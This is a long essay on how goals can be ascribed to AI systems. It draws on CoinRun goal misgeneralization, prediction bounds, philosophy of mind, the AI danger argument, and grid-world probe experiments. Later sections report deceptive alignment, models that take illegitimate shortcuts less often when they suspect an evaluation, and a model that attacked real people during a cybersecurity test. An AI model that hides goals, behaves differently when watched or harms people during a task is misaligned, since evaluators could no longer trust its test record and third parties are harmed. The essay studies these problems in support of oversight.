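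An agent can ignore the coin and still pick it up often. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the *CoinRun* experiment with 100,000 training levels, and the agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. But a baseline policy that just kept moving right, with random jumps, got it in 55.50%, because the coin was often on the way. The 3.63-point difference may just mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and other hazards. In one level, the trained agent missed the coin and then kept jumping against the right-hand wall, with the coin still visible behind it.

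The agent may have failed because it was trying to move right, or because it was heading for a tall wall that faced left. Langosco and colleagues ran further experiments, which favoured the first explanation. They also found that two parts of the network had learned different stand-ins for the coin. The actor, which chooses actions, had learned to move right, while the critic, which estimates future reward, had learned to value a location.

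Langosco and colleagues found similar results in other games. In one maze, they rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. In another, the agent had to collect keys to open chests, and only opening chests earned a reward. In training, there were twice as many chests as keys. When they reversed the ratio, the agent usually collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although most of the extra keys were useless.

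When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2% of the CoinRun training levels, the agent became much more likely to go after it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which training with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. Mazes needed more variety. When Langosco and colleagues placed the reward at random within a small area in the top right corner, the agent kept heading for the corner, and only a much larger area stopped it. Nobody can infer from the CoinRun figure how much variety another task would need.

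Armstrong and colleagues instead used a proprietary algorithm called ACE. Their agent first explored 50 of the new levels without reward. ACE then compared the agent's observations with the training levels and produced two candidate reward functions, one for getting the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end. An agent trained on the average of the two got the coin in 65.42% of the test levels. A person could also choose between the candidates by looking at two pictures, which supplies one bit of information. After further training on the coin reward, the agent succeeded in 71.70% of levels.

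Armstrong and colleagues describe this as solving the CoinRun challenge, but their best agent still missed more than a quarter of the coins, and they tested it in only one game. The more useful result is that choosing between the two candidate goals took little information once somebody had identified them. Identifying them was easy in CoinRun because the experimenters had built the ambiguity into the game.

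In the experiment, the coin was always at the end of the training levels, so the reward couldn't favour an agent that wanted the coin over one that wanted to go right. For the same reason, nobody who watched the trained agent on those levels could tell which kind it was.

### Which choices can an observer rule out?

In CoinRun, observers were wrong about the agent's goal. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) show that observers can also fail to predict an agent whose goal they know. The paper opens with the example of a bear that hibernates as if it believed that cold weather makes food scarce. Someone who attributes this belief to the bear can try to predict what bears will do as the climate changes, and Bellot and colleagues ask how far such predictions can go.

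They assume that the agent has a causal model of the world and chooses the decision with the highest expected utility under that model. The agent is also "grounded", meaning that its model correctly predicts the effects of each possible decision in the training environment. The observer knows all of these effects, including the utility, but doesn't know the agent's model. The observer can rule out a decision in a new environment if every model that fits these facts implies that it would be worse than some alternative.

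Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. In training, 60% of patients do well on treatment 1 and 40% on treatment 0. Doctors now want to use the AI for patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at a certain level. In training, 40% of patients already had that level. All of them did well on treatment 1, and half did well on treatment 0.

The training results don't show what would happen if the drug gave the other 60% of patients this blood pressure, so the AI's model could contain anything about them. In the worst case for treatment 1, all of them do badly on it and well on treatment 0. Including the patients whose results are known, 40% of all patients would then do well on treatment 1, compared with 80% on treatment 0. In the best case, everyone does well on treatment 1, compared with 20% on treatment 0. The AI's estimate of treatment 1's advantage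 could therefore be anywhere from −0.4 to +0.8.

Bellot and colleagues give two models that fit the training data perfectly but lead to opposite decisions.

| Share of patients expected to do well | Treatment 1 | Treatment 0 | AI's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training environment, both models | 0.6 | 0.4 | Treatment 1 |
| Blood pressure fixed, model A | 0.8 | 0.2 | Treatment 1 |
| Blood pressure fixed, model B | 0.4 | 0.8 | Treatment 0 |

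The two versions of the AI have the same goal and have always behaved the same way. They differ only in what they expect to happen under conditions neither has encountered.

For a problem of this kind, the bound has a simple form. Let q be the share of training patients who already had the new blood pressure. Let a be the proportion of them who do well on one treatment, and b the proportion who do well on the other. The smallest advantage that the AI could attribute to the first treatment is:

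q·(a − b) − (1 − q)

The first part comes from patients like the new ones, and the second assumes the worst case for all other patients. If the result is above zero, the observer can be sure the AI will not choose the other treatment. The table shows how large the difference a − b has to be.

| Training patients with the new blood pressure, q | Difference needed to rule out the worse treatment |
|---|---|
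| 50% or fewer | No difference is large enough |
| 60% | More than 67 percentage points |
| 80% | More than 25 points |
| 90% | More than 11 points |
| 99% | More than 1 point |

In this simple case, past behaviour can guarantee something about the new conditions only if most of the training cases were already like them. More general versions of the bound allow for other information the AI has about each patient. The bounds also tighten if the AI is grounded in several environments. But if the observer knows that blood pressure will change but not how, they can't rule out any decision.

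Relaxing the assumptions makes prediction harder. When Bellot and colleagues allowed the AI's model to be slightly wrong about the training environment, the lowest possible advantage of treatment 1 fell from −0.4 to −0.55. It is −0.64 if the AI pursues a substitute for the patients' health that agrees with it in at least 90% of the cases where patients do well. If the observer knows nothing about how the AI's goal is related to the patients' health, it is −1, the bottom of the scale, and the observer can't infer anything about the AI's choice from its past behaviour.

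These bounds are guarantees, so they must hold for every model that fits the data, including some that training would be very unlikely to produce. An observer who accepts predictions that are only probable can often predict more, but this relies on an assumption about which models training tends to produce, and the behavioural data don't supply that assumption.

### No fact, or a fact that nobody has found?

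When two goal ascriptions fit the same behaviour equally well, there may be a fact about which is right that the evidence doesn't settle, which philosophers call underdetermination, or there may be no such fact, which they call indeterminacy. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine relied on this distinction when he argued that translation is indeterminate. He imagined a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The word might mean "rabbit", but it might also mean "undetached rabbit part", since wherever there is a rabbit there are also parts of one.

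Noam Chomsky objected that all scientific theories go beyond the evidence for them, yet nobody concludes that there are no facts about tables and trees. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Quine replied that even after people settle on a complete theory of nature, which fixes all the physical facts, translators can still choose between "rabbit" and "undetached rabbit part". He concluded that there is no fact about which translation is correct.

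The same test works for goals. For an interpretationist, the relevant facts include what the system has done so far and what it would do in every situation. If one of two goals fits those facts better, the choice between them is underdetermined at present, and further observation could settle it. If both fit equally well, the choice is indeterminate.

| Tied descriptions | What would decide between them? | Status |
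|---|---|---|
| The cheese is worth 1, or 2 on a doubled scale | Nothing needs to, since they are the same claim | No disagreement |
| The mouse wants the cheese, or wants to go right | Moving the cheese | Underdetermined |
| The CoinRun agent wants the coin, or wants to go right | Moving the coin, as Langosco and colleagues did | Underdetermined until the test |
| The medical AI has model A, or model B | Its choice when blood pressure is fixed | Underdetermined |
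| Ella will kill herself, or she won't | What she does | Underdetermined beforehand |
| Brown's account of Ella's beliefs is the true one, or Jones's is | Nothing, if they still tie over everything she would do | Indeterminate, according to Dennett |
| The mouse wants cheese and is rational, or hates it and is anti-rational | No behaviour could | Indeterminate, unless the intentional stance's assumption of rationality excludes one of them |

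Dennett's example of Ella combines two questions. The first is whether she will kill herself, which has an answer that anyone who wants to help her needs to find. The second is which interpretation describes what she really believes, and Dennett claims that no deeper fact decides this. His argument gives no reason to think that the first question is indeterminate, or that people should stop looking for evidence about it.

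A realist would classify the last two rows differently. If having a goal consists in having a certain inner state, the mouse has either a state that represents cheese as good or one that represents it as bad. Behaviour alone wouldn't show which, but we might find out by examining its inner states.

The philosopher David Lewis doubted that radical indeterminacy exists. He thought that if two interpretations met every known requirement but attributed very different beliefs and desires to someone, that would only show that philosophers had not yet found all the requirements. He later proposed that interpreters should prefer natural categories to gerrymandered ones, such as a colour that is green until a certain date and blue afterwards. Goals can be gerrymandered in the same way. For example, "It wants cheese until next January and the exit after that" fits everything the mouse has done so far.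 Lewis's rule gives a reason to think the mouse doesn't have this goal, and observers can check in January whether it starts heading for the exit.

Dennett expected some ties between interpretations to last. He accepted that one interpretation sometimes turns out to be much better than its rivals, but added "don't count on it". With a trained network, however, most ties that matter for prediction are cases of underdetermination. After training, the network's fixed settings and the input together determine the probability of every possible output. So before Langosco and colleagues moved the coin, there was already a fact about what their agent would do when they did, but they couldn't have learned it from the agent's behaviour on the training levels.

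## Does the argument that AI is dangerous survive if goals are only predictive patterns?

The CoinRun agent's unintended goal did no harm, because it only made the agent run past a coin in a video game. Many AI safety researchers fear that a far more capable system could go wrong in the same way with much more at stake, and they usually explain the danger by describing what such a system would want. If wanting something only means fitting a predictive pattern, that explanation needs checking, because a pattern in past behaviour doesn't guarantee future behaviour.

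Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares gave a well-known version of the argument that AI is dangerous in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Computers Don't Want* (2025), a review on a computer science blog, reduces the argument to three claims: people can view advanced AI as though it has desires, its needs will be incompatible with humanity's, and it will be capable of wiping people out. The reviewer does not doubt that a clever AI set on destroying humanity could do so, but questions whether people should reason about AI as though it had preferences.

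The table divides the argument into smaller steps and gives the use that each one makes of a goal ascription.

| Step in the argument | What it uses a goal ascription for | How it could be false |
|---|---|---|
| People will be able to predict highly capable systems well by ascribing goals to them | Summarising behaviour, whatever the goal is | Systems could do difficult tasks through many separate habits |
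| Some of these goals will differ from the ones developers intended | Comparing the most predictive goal with the intended one | Training could reliably produce the intended goal |
| The systems will pursue the same goals in situations unlike any that people have observed | Forecasting new behaviour from old | The pattern could break down outside familiar conditions |
| In some of those situations, success would be catastrophic | Working out what a competent system would do to succeed | The system could be too weak, or people could stop it |

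Suppose the delivery drone earns a reward in training whenever a pressure mat on the doorstep registers a weight. The goal of delivering parcels and the goal of putting weight on mats then predict the same flights. If the drone later passes a building site, the first goal predicts that it will ignore the bricks, and the second predicts that it may pick one up and drop it on the nearest mat. That would not be a catastrophe, but the same ambiguity would matter much more in a system that ran a hospital or a power grid.

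### Wanting in the behaviourist sense

In the book's online *Resources for Chapter 3*, Yudkowsky and Soares explain that by "wants" they mean that an AI will behave as though it wants things. That is, it will anticipate obstacles, adapt when circumstances change and reliably steer towards certain outcomes. They don't claim that it will have human-like desires. An interpretationist can accept this definition because it is close to Dennett's criterion. Whether capable systems will meet it is an empirical question.

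Another of the book's supplements, *The Road to Wanting*, illustrates the definition with a wasp that the French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre studied. The wasp leaves a cricket outside her burrow, goes in to inspect the burrow, then comes out and drags the cricket inside. Each of the forty times Fabre moved the cricket during the inspection, she brought it back to the entrance and inspected the burrow again. A wasp from another colony of the same species seemed to catch on after two or three repetitions and dragged the cricket straight in. The two wasps would have behaved alike if Fabre had left them alone, so only his interference revealed that "she wants the cricket in the burrow" predicts one of them much better than the other.

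In a LessWrong essay, *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, Soares argues that being good at long tasks and behaving as if one wants things are more or less the same fact. Nobody can plan a large, novel engineering project completely in advance, because unforeseen obstacles keep arising. A system that succeeds anyway must keep finding new routes to the same target, and an observer will predict it best by ascribing that target to it. When Soares wrote the essay, language models did badly at long projects and didn't seem to want much. AI agents now work through such projects, so his claim no longer concerns only hypothetical systems. Soares adds that a system trained to achieve a particular outcome must want something, but not necessarily that outcome, which is how the unintended goals in the argument could arise.

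Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, objected that "want" changes its meaning partway through this reasoning. If someone prompts a model to get X and it proposes good strategies that adapt to obstacles, then it wants X in Soares's sense. But a user can change what this model wants by changing the prompt. The argument for danger depends on wants that people can't control this way and can't easily test for. Showing that capable systems have the controllable kind therefore doesn't show that they will undermine safety measures.

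A commenter made a similar point about chess programs, Dennett's original example. A chess program makes excellent long-term plans but does nothing to stop its opponent from overturning the board or swapping pieces. The goal of winning predicts its moves in any legal position, but not its response when someone interferes with the game. An interpretationist can restate both objections by saying that a goal predicts a system's behaviour over some range of conditions, and that showing it does so over a narrow range isn't enough for the danger argument.

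The range also depends on where an observer draws the system's boundary. Another commenter imagined a model with no goals about the outside world, placed inside a larger program that repeatedly asks it how to advance some project. An observer might find a worrying goal by studying the whole program, but would find none by studying only the model's inputs and outputs.

### What coherence theorems don't prove

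Some writers hoped to show mathematically that highly capable systems would have goals. They relied on coherence arguments, which are meant to show that an agent that doesn't maximise expected utility will follow a dominated strategy. *There are no coherence theorems* defines this as a strategy that is worse than some alternative in at least one respect the agent cares about and better in none. The usual example is someone who prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, and who will pay a cent for each improvement. Starting with an apple, they pay to swap it for a cherry, the cherry for a banana and the banana for an apple. They end up with the fruit they started with and three cents less. These writers reasoned that a very capable AI would presumably not waste its resources like this, so it would maximise expected utility and therefore be goal-directed.

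Shah rejected the last inference in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*. He used the triviality objection that any behaviour maximises some utility function, so maximising one doesn't make a system goal-directed in any worrying sense. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* likewise concludes that coherence arguments don't rule out any behaviour, including behaviour without a goal. The fruit trader loses out only if they care about money and fruit. If they enjoy swapping, three swaps may be worth more to them than the three cents they paid.

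*There are no coherence theorems* goes further and denies that any theorem establishes what coherence arguments claim about dominated strategies. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues against Shah that there is still pressure towards goals, even if there is no guarantee. For example, developers who saw an agent repeatedly paying for the same piece of fruit would probably retrain it, because they wanted certain results in the world. That may well be true, but it is a claim about how developers and systems respond to waste, and it needs its own evidence.

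Shah's point therefore rules out one proposed proof that capable systems will have goals of the relevant kind. It does not affect Soares's reasoning about obstacles, because that reasoning is about particular targets in the world rather than just any utility function.

### A catastrophe that nobody has observed

Shah raised a different problem in his reply to Jack Koch's essay on the intentional stance. People who argue that AI is dangerous predict that a system will do something after its release that it has never done before, and that this will cause human extinction. They usually explain this by saying that the system will be pursuing the wrong goal. Shah asked why the intentional stance should keep predicting the system's behaviour reliably, if having a goal just means that it does so. The stance has worked in the circumstances people have observed, and none of those involved human extinction.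 He thought that anyone who accepts Koch's account of agency should conclude that the case for danger was never really about agency and needs other support, such as details of how the system works, extrapolation from trends, or an analysis of what kinds of system training tends to produce.

Shah's argument allows that people can predict unprecedented events. An engineer may be sure that a bridge will fall in a wind stronger than any on record, but that confidence comes from knowing the strength of the steel and the force of the wind. The bridge's past behavior in lighter winds would suggest that it will stand. Koch's own essay acknowledges that predictions from the intentional stance can fail when conditions change.

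Koch answered that goal ascriptions could be required to predict what a system does in new situations as well as fit the behaviour people have already seen. To find an ascription that meets this requirement, an observer would want it to match the processes that produce the behaviour as closely as possible, which means making assumptions about the system's design and the effects of its training. Koch saw these as extra assumptions that explain why an ascription will keep working, while the intentional stance would still explain what it is for a system to have a goal.

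This reply protects the definition but concedes Shah's point about evidence. Koch agreed that the intentional stance alone isn't enough to make the case for danger. Raising the standard for having a goal doesn't show which systems meet it. If the drone's goal only has to fit its flights so far, then "it wants to bring people parcels" and "it wants weight on mats" both qualify, and neither establishes what it will do with a brick. If the goal also has to fit its flights over building sites, the right ascription does establish this, but nobody can identify it without learning something about bricks or about how the drone works.

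Under the easier standard, people can often show that a capable system has a goal, but they can't infer that it will pursue that goal in new situations. Under the stricter standard, that inference is true almost by definition, but it is much harder to show that a system has any particular goal. Christiano described the mistake of starting an argument with the easier standard and switching to the stricter one later.

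Shah's objection also applies to arguments that AI is safe. Someone who concludes that a chatbot will never do anything terrible, because it has wanted to help in a million conversations, is also extending a pattern to conditions nobody has seen. Bellot and colleagues' bounds show how little past behaviour can guarantee about either safety or danger, and CoinRun shows that a system can carry an unintended goal into new situations. The danger argument survives Shah's objection as an argument about what might happen, but to show that the catastrophe is likely, its proponents need evidence that a particular harmful pattern would extend to unfamiliar conditions.

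### Can a system have a goal that it has never shown?

The argument also assumes that a system could have a dangerous goal before it has done anything dangerous. This seems hard to reconcile with the view that goals are patterns in behaviour. Byrne examined the same difficulty for beliefs. He described an ideal interpreter who uses everyday methods of working out what someone believes, but never misapplies them, never loses concentration and never gets the non-mental facts wrong.

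Suppose a man walking alone in a forest glimpses a rabbit sitting still in tall grass. He thinks "a rabbit", moves exactly as he would have if he had missed it, and has forgotten it by the end of his walk. For a moment he believed that there was a rabbit ahead, but an interpreter who knows only his actual movements can't tell that he did. The man might even say sincerely afterwards that he saw no rabbits. Byrne doubts that knowing what went on in the man's brain at the time would necessarily help the interpreter either.

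One reason to say the man had the belief is that it might have affected what he did. He is helpful and dislikes rabbits, so if he had met a rabbit hunter a moment later, he would have told him what he had seen. Byrne calls this the problem of actuality, and concludes that the interpreter must know what the subject would have done as well as what he did.

Interpretationism can be read in two ways. On the actual-behaviour reading, only what a system has done counts, so the man never believed in the rabbit, and a system that has never acted on a goal doesn't have that goal. On the dispositional reading, what the system would do in other circumstances counts too. The dispositional reading gives the right answer about the rabbit. It also fits Dennett's criterion better, because he required a believer's behaviour to be predictable, and behaviour can be predictable before anyone has tried to predict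 it. On the actual-behaviour reading, a new drone running a copy of the old drone's software would have no goals until it left its box, even though it would respond to everything just as the old one does.

Byrne doesn't think that interpretationists can easily adopt the dispositional reading. Someone interpreting a friend, or an anthropologist meeting an unfamiliar tribe, doesn't know vast numbers of facts about what their subjects would have done in other circumstances. An interpreter who knew all this would no longer be an idealised version of an ordinary observer. The facts also can't include what the subjects would have believed or wanted, because the interpreter is supposed to discover facts of that kind.

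This is a serious objection to the thesis Byrne was attacking, that an ideal interpreter's judgements are guaranteed to match people's beliefs and desires. It is a weaker objection to the idea that goals depend on dispositions, and Byrne stresses that he isn't arguing against the view that mental facts depend on dispositions to behave. His complaint about missing knowledge is also weaker for AI systems. Nobody can send the same man into the forest a thousand times and add a hunter on half the walks, but an experimenter can run this kind of test on copies of a network.

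On the dispositional reading, a concealed goal is an ordinary unknown fact about what a system would do, like the melting point of an untested alloy. But a disposition to do something strange in one odd situation isn't a goal. If the drone would drop a parcel in a pond because a certain shade of green confuses its camera, that doesn't mean it wants to fill ponds with parcels. It would have that goal only if ascribing it were the best way to predict what the drone would do in untested conditions, for example because it would go round obstacles to reach the pond. The system must also have the disposition as it is now, without retraining, since enough retraining could make almost any network do almost anything.

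### When a system expects a test

Another of Byrne's examples is closer to the worry about AI. A man looks at a cup on a table in good light, agrees that it is there, and reaches for it when the tea is ready to pour. Anyone would say he believes the cup is there, but he might think it is a clever illusion and be playing along to hide that he has noticed the trick. Although Byrne admits that this is a little wild, the interpreter can't rule it out from what the man has done, and would need to know what he would do in other circumstances.

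In 2019, Evan Hubinger and co-authors described a similar possibility for trained systems, which they called deceptive alignment. A deceptively aligned system has a goal its developers didn't intend, but knows that they are training it and expects them to change it if it behaves badly. It therefore behaves well during training to serve its own goal. The idea was theoretical at the time. An observer would predict good behaviour during training from either the concealed goal or the intended one, so that behaviour wouldn't help them tell which goal such a system really had.

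Models now often suspect that they are being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published in December by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines models before their release, discusses this among the reasons oversight is becoming more difficult. In one of these tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). The figure doesn't mean that the model was hiding a goal, because a model that suspects a test may still behave as it would otherwise.

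Whether we should ascribe a goal to a model depends on whether it acts differently when it suspects it is being evaluated. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the LessWrong contributor cheema (2026) uses "evaluation invariance" for the extent to which a model behaves the same whether or not it believes it is being evaluated. Cheema complains that Anthropic published little or nothing about how far suspicion changed Mythos 5.2's behaviour, or in which direction.

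In a small experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave a related model, Claude Fable 5.2, a task that tempted it to take an illegitimate shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. The line may also have hinted that the user cared about how the model did the task, in which case a model with the goal of pleasing the user would react the same way. But if the result holds up, "it avoids shortcuts" predicts Fable 5.2's behaviour much better when the prompt mentions measurement than when it doesn't.

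Byrne describes a similar case, in which a man with astonishing senses believes, on overwhelming evidence, that nobody is observing him. If an interpreter began to observe him, however discreetly, he would notice and change his mind, so no interpreter could discover the belief. Defenders of interpretationism could say that the interpreter's verdict covers only what the subject believes while being interpreted. Byrne replies that they would then have no account of subjects whom nobody is interpreting. Tests that a model detects have the same limitation, because they show only how it behaves when it detects a test.

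A good test record can still be useful evidence if the model sometimes fails to recognise tests. Suppose a model suspects it is being tested in 96% of test runs, at random, and misbehaves in the rest. Its chance of getting through 100 tests without misbehaving is 0.96¹⁰⁰, or about 1.7%, so a clean record would be strong evidence that the model being tested isn't of this kind. If it suspected a test in 99.9% of runs, the chance would be about 90%, and a clean record would be very little evidence. If it recognised every test, it would never misbehave in one, so running more tests wouldn't help.

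A model's suspicion that its situation is simulated also makes its bad behaviour harder to interpret. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity evaluations, an earlier model, Mythos 5, tried to attack real people unconnected to the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model frequently reasoned that its targets were only simulated, but its justifications were invalid.

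An observer could excuse the model by saying it meant no harm and had a false belief. But Mythos 5 also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The false belief doesn't predict that answer, so the observer would need a further excuse, like the person who insisted that Ella had mistaken the bullets for chocolates. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence of a problem even when the model reasons that the situation is simulated.

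Whether a model that passes its tests has a concealed goal therefore depends on what it would do if it were confident that nobody was testing it. On the dispositional reading, there is an answer even if behavioural tests can't find it. Researchers have begun to run auditing experiments to see whether investigators can uncover a hidden goal by other means.

### What "really wants" has to mean

The argument that AI is dangerous doesn't depend on whether a system feels desire, which may be what people have in mind when they ask what it really wants. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that superintelligent machines would not be conscious, and in *Are you saying machines will become conscious?*, another of the book's supplements, they add that this guess isn't important to their argument. They expect machines to predict and steer the world without needing human-like experience, just as a robot arm works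 without the blood a human arm needs. An unfeeling system could still shut down a power grid, though whether a system has feelings may affect how people ought to treat it.

Others mean a state inside the system that represents the goal and steers its behaviour. The argument doesn't need such a state to exist either. A system that reliably pursued a harmful goal would do the same damage whether its behaviour came from a single stored representation or many trained habits. Finding such a state would still help to answer Shah's question about new conditions.

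A smoker who is trying to give up may say they don't really want a cigarette, meaning they wouldn't keep the desire on reflection. The basic argument doesn't require AI systems to have goals that survive reflection, because a system could do great harm pursuing a goal it would have dropped after a week's thought. Some versions do require goals that last, such as those where a system works towards an outcome for years or resists attempts to change what it wants. A commenter on Soares's essay observed that many human wants aren't like this. The commenter cares about getting outdoors every day while it brings some benefit, but makes no effort to preserve that desire if the benefit goes. If the goals of AI systems are mostly of this kind, the systems could pursue them very competently and still let people replace those goals.

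The danger argument does need a goal to be a pattern that holds under wider conditions than anyone has observed. In this sense, saying that a chatbot doesn't really want to help, and only wants high ratings, means that the assumption that it wants high ratings would predict its behaviour better if helping people and pleasing them ever required different replies. An interpretationist can accept that this claim is true or false before anyone checks, without supposing a deeper fact about the chatbot's desires.

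For the argument to work, the pattern only has to hold where the system has the ability and the opportunity to cause serious harm. A goal that predicted the system's behaviour well in those conditions would be dangerous even if it predicted nothing elsewhere. The chess program's goal of winning is harmless because it predicts only moves in a chess game.

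## What evidence shows which goal ascription will hold in new conditions?

Several goals can fit an AI system's past behaviour equally well. To predict which will hold in new conditions, an observer can test the system under changed conditions, read the network's internal activity, practise on models with a planted goal, or study how training shaped the system.

### Changing what an action leads to

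Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, define agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world in a different way, so the definition itself describes an experiment. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would change that price if it learned that its customers had become more price-sensitive. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

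They think Orseau and colleagues' comparison of agents and devices could mistake the rock for an agent, because it considers only what a system actually does. Orseau and colleagues could reply that "it stays put" describes the rock more simply. The objection is stronger for a system that makes a single yes-or-no choice, because no description can be much shorter than the choice itself.

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time and otherwise on the left, and ice makes the mouse slip in the opposite direction 25% of the time. A mouse that tries to go right gets the cheese 70% of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1), and one that tries to go left gets it 30% of the time. An experimenter can move the cheese so that it is usually on the left, or change the ice so that the mouse usually slips. The table shows which way the mouse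 should try to go under three ascriptions.

| Conditions | It wants the cheese | It wants to be on the right-hand square | It has a habit of stepping right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Right | Right | Right |
| Cheese usually on the left | Left | Right | Right |
| Mouse usually slips | Left | Left | Right |
| Both changes | Right | Left | Right |

Moving the cheese distinguishes the first ascription from the other two, but only changing the ice can distinguish wanting to be on the right from a habit of stepping right.

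A similar test can show whether an outcome is a goal or only a means to one. The experimenter breaks the link between the outcome and whatever it leads to, then checks whether the system still pursues it. Suppose the mouse gets the cheese whichever square it reaches. A mouse that wanted only cheese would have no reason to adjust to changes in the ice, so one that still adjusts must want the square for some other reason.

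These tests assume that the mouse finds out about each change, for example through repeated trials. If the cheese has moved and the mouse still goes right, it may want something else, or it may not have noticed the change. The results also depend on what the experimenter includes in the model. If the model leaves out the cheese, the square will look like the mouse's final goal.

This definition has the odd consequence that a trained network generally isn't an agent by itself. A thermostat isn't one either, because it wouldn't adapt if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. They say the same about reinforcement learning. The training process adapts when actions have different effects, but the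 finished policy generally doesn't, because its settings no longer change.

An interpretationist doesn't have to accept this as a definition of having goals. The CoinRun agent's settings were fixed too, yet "it wants to go right" predicted how it would get past obstacles in levels it had never seen. But the distinction helps with prediction. If developers retrain a system after conditions change, the goal that describes the training process better predicts what the new version will do; otherwise, only the goal that describes the finished policy matters. Language models are a mixed case because they can learn about a change from the prompt and adapt to it without changing their settings.

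### A key that opens nothing

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* describes experiments of this kind on GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model whose weights are public. The model was shown a grid as text, with a symbol for each square, and chose one move at a time. Its task was to reach a goal square in as few steps as possible. The experimenters used 300 grids, which were 7 to 15 squares wide and ranged from having no inner walls to being full mazes. The model made the best possible move 97.3% of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7% on the largest. A natural description is that the model wants to reach the goal square but makes more mistakes when the task is harder.

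The experimenters then reflected the grids, rotated them, transposed them (swapping rows and columns), and exchanged the start and the goal. None of these changes makes the task harder, and none significantly affected the model's performance. This counts against the idea that the model did well only because of how the grids were arranged.

Averages like these can hide a bias toward one direction, though. A model biased toward moving right would do better on the original grid than on its mirror image when the original goal was on the right, and worse when it was on the left. If the original grids had goals on both sides equally often, these differences would cancel out. Comparing results by the direction of the goal would reveal the bias.

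Other grids contained a key. In some, a locked door blocked the way to the goal, so the model had to fetch the key first. It succeeded every time. In others there was no door, so the key was useless. The model still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, and 97.2% of its moves were optimal. But it picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key.

The other 3% of moves contain a second pattern, like the one Brown found in what Jones took for noise. Someone who knew only about the model's aim of reaching the goal would miss it. If half of all wrong moves would head towards the key by chance, knowing about the key saves 0.19 bits per wrong move, the same as knowing about the bars saves per dot in a Dennett frame with 25% noise. The pattern hardly affects the model's overall score because wrong moves are so rare, but anyone who wants to predict its mistakes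 needs to know about it.

The key can influence the model's route more when picking it up doesn't make the route longer. In a third set of grids, two equally short paths led to the exit, and one had a useless key on it. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. The goal of reaching the exit quickly can't explain this preference, since both paths were the same length.

The experimenters suggest that the model learned in training to associate keys with progress in games, and that the prompt's instructions didn't fully suppress the association. But the prompt also explained how keys and doors work and stressed that the agent must pick up the key before it can open a door, so the model may instead have over-applied these instructions. If so, it should stop pursuing keys when the prompt doesn't mention their use. If the association comes from training, the model should still pursue keys without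 that mention, but not an unfamiliar symbol that replaces the key. Both explanations fit the results so far, so it isn't yet clear where else the model would go out of its way for a key.

### Reading the map behind a mistake

A system that makes a wrong move in a maze may not be trying to reach the goal, or it may be mistaken about where things are. Behaviour alone often can't separate these explanations, so the grid-world experimenters looked for independent evidence of what the network believed about the grid. They trained a probe to classify a square as wall, open space, agent or goal, using the square's coordinates and the network's internal activity. Applying the probe to every square produced a map of the grid as the network seemed to represent it.

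The maps were correct for roughly 70% of squares. They were blurred, often marking several neighbouring squares as the goal. But even on the largest grids, the most likely position for the goal or the agent was on average less than two squares from the true one.

The experimenters then worked out which moves would be best if the decoded map were correct. Suppose the goal is straight above the agent, but the map shows it above and slightly to the left. Moving left is a mistake in the real grid but sensible on the map. On average, 57.9% of the model's apparent mistakes were optimal on its decoded map. This favours the explanation that the model wants to reach the goal but is wrong about where the goal is, over the one that it sometimes stops trying. The explanations also predict different results in new conditions, since only the first implies that a clearer description of the grid would prevent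 most of the mistakes.

The figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because some mistakes would also be optimal on an unrelated map. In an open grid, two of the four moves usually bring the agent closer to a target. The share of mistakes that were optimal on the decoded map was 88.4% in grids with few walls but only 37.4% in full mazes, where fewer moves are optimal. The decoded maps also predicted the model's moves less accurately overall than the real grid did. Averaged over the grid sizes, 82.5% of moves were optimal on the decoded map and 86.9% in the real grid.

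The experimenters think this is because each map reduced a blurred position to a single square. When they allowed for several likely positions, the maps accounted for more moves than the real grid did. But every extra position gives the model more chances to match a move, so some of this improvement was inevitable.

A probe can also find information that the network doesn't use. To test whether the network used the map, the experimenters recorded its activity on one grid and inserted it while the network was working on another, where the agent or the goal was in a different place. If the network used the inserted activity to choose its move, the move should change. Inserting activity at a single layer never changed the move in 456 attempts, although the probe could read the map from a single layer. Inserting it at every layer did change the move, but only when it was inserted at certain parts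 of the text. This shows that the network uses the information somewhere, but replacing activity at every layer doesn't show that it uses the map the probe found.

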